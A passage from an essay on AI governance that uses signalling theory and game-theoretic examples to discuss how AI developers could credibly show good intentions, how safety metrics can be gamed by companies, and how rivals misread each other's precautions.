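In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) gives a different reason not to depend on audits and penalties alone: companies will endlessly look for loopholes and regulators will endlessly close them. She thinks a pure alignment of values is out of reach and recommends adjusting demands on companies until behaving well is also their best strategy. This is sensible, but it again gives us reason only to rely on companies, not to trust their goodwill.

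### Signalling good intentions

A developer with good intentions still has to convince others of them. Rosenstock points out that the people who write a company's ethical principles may mean every word, and the principles may still be no reliable guide to what the company will do. A statement carries information only if companies that make it behave differently from companies that don't.

Some signals are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it would be difficult to catch. Other signals can work because the sender gives something up to send them. Suppose any developer gains 2 units from being believed, because its rivals then slow down. By delaying training, a developer that wants a joint pause loses 1 unit, and one that plans to break the pause loses 3. Only the sincere developer will delay, so rivals can infer from a delay that a developer is sincere.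 But if being believed brought a gain of 4, both would delay and rivals would learn nothing. The more a deceiver could gain from a rival's pause, the more a developer must give up to send a convincing signal, and at some point even a sincere developer would lose more than it gained by sending one.

Rosenstock describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players who have defected can apologise. Cooperation can spread if apologies require a sacrifice or are hard to fake, but only if the same players meet often enough and some are willing to risk being exploited by accepting an apology. Neither of these last two conditions is likely to hold in a short race between suspicious rivals.

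Signals can also become less informative. Once regulators or customers reward a high score on a safety test, companies have a reason to raise the score without improving safety. They can also publish their good results and leave out the bad ones, which misleads people even though every published statement is true. Rosenstock therefore favours varied evidence over any single measure.

### How rivals misread each other

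Even an honest developer may look threatening. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that a precaution that one side considers reasonable can look like aggression to the other.

Suppose A is 60% sure that B would return its cooperation, and then learns that B is building a large reserve of computing power. An aggressive developer would build one 90% of the time. A cooperative developer might also build one, as insurance in case A races. If A realises that a cooperative developer would do so 60% of the time, its trust in B falls only to 50%. If A assumes the figure is just 10%, its trust falls to about 14%. A sees the same evidence in both cases, but loses much more trust when it doesn't understand that B is afraid of A.

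B could explain the reserve in advance, but an aggressive developer would offer the same explanation. It would help more if B let others inspect the reserve, or chose a precaution that would be of little use in a race. The essay suggests that rivals start with joint projects that require little of either side, such as safety standards and verification methods. These could make later inspections possible, but a rival's willingness to join such undemanding projects is weak evidence of its intentions.
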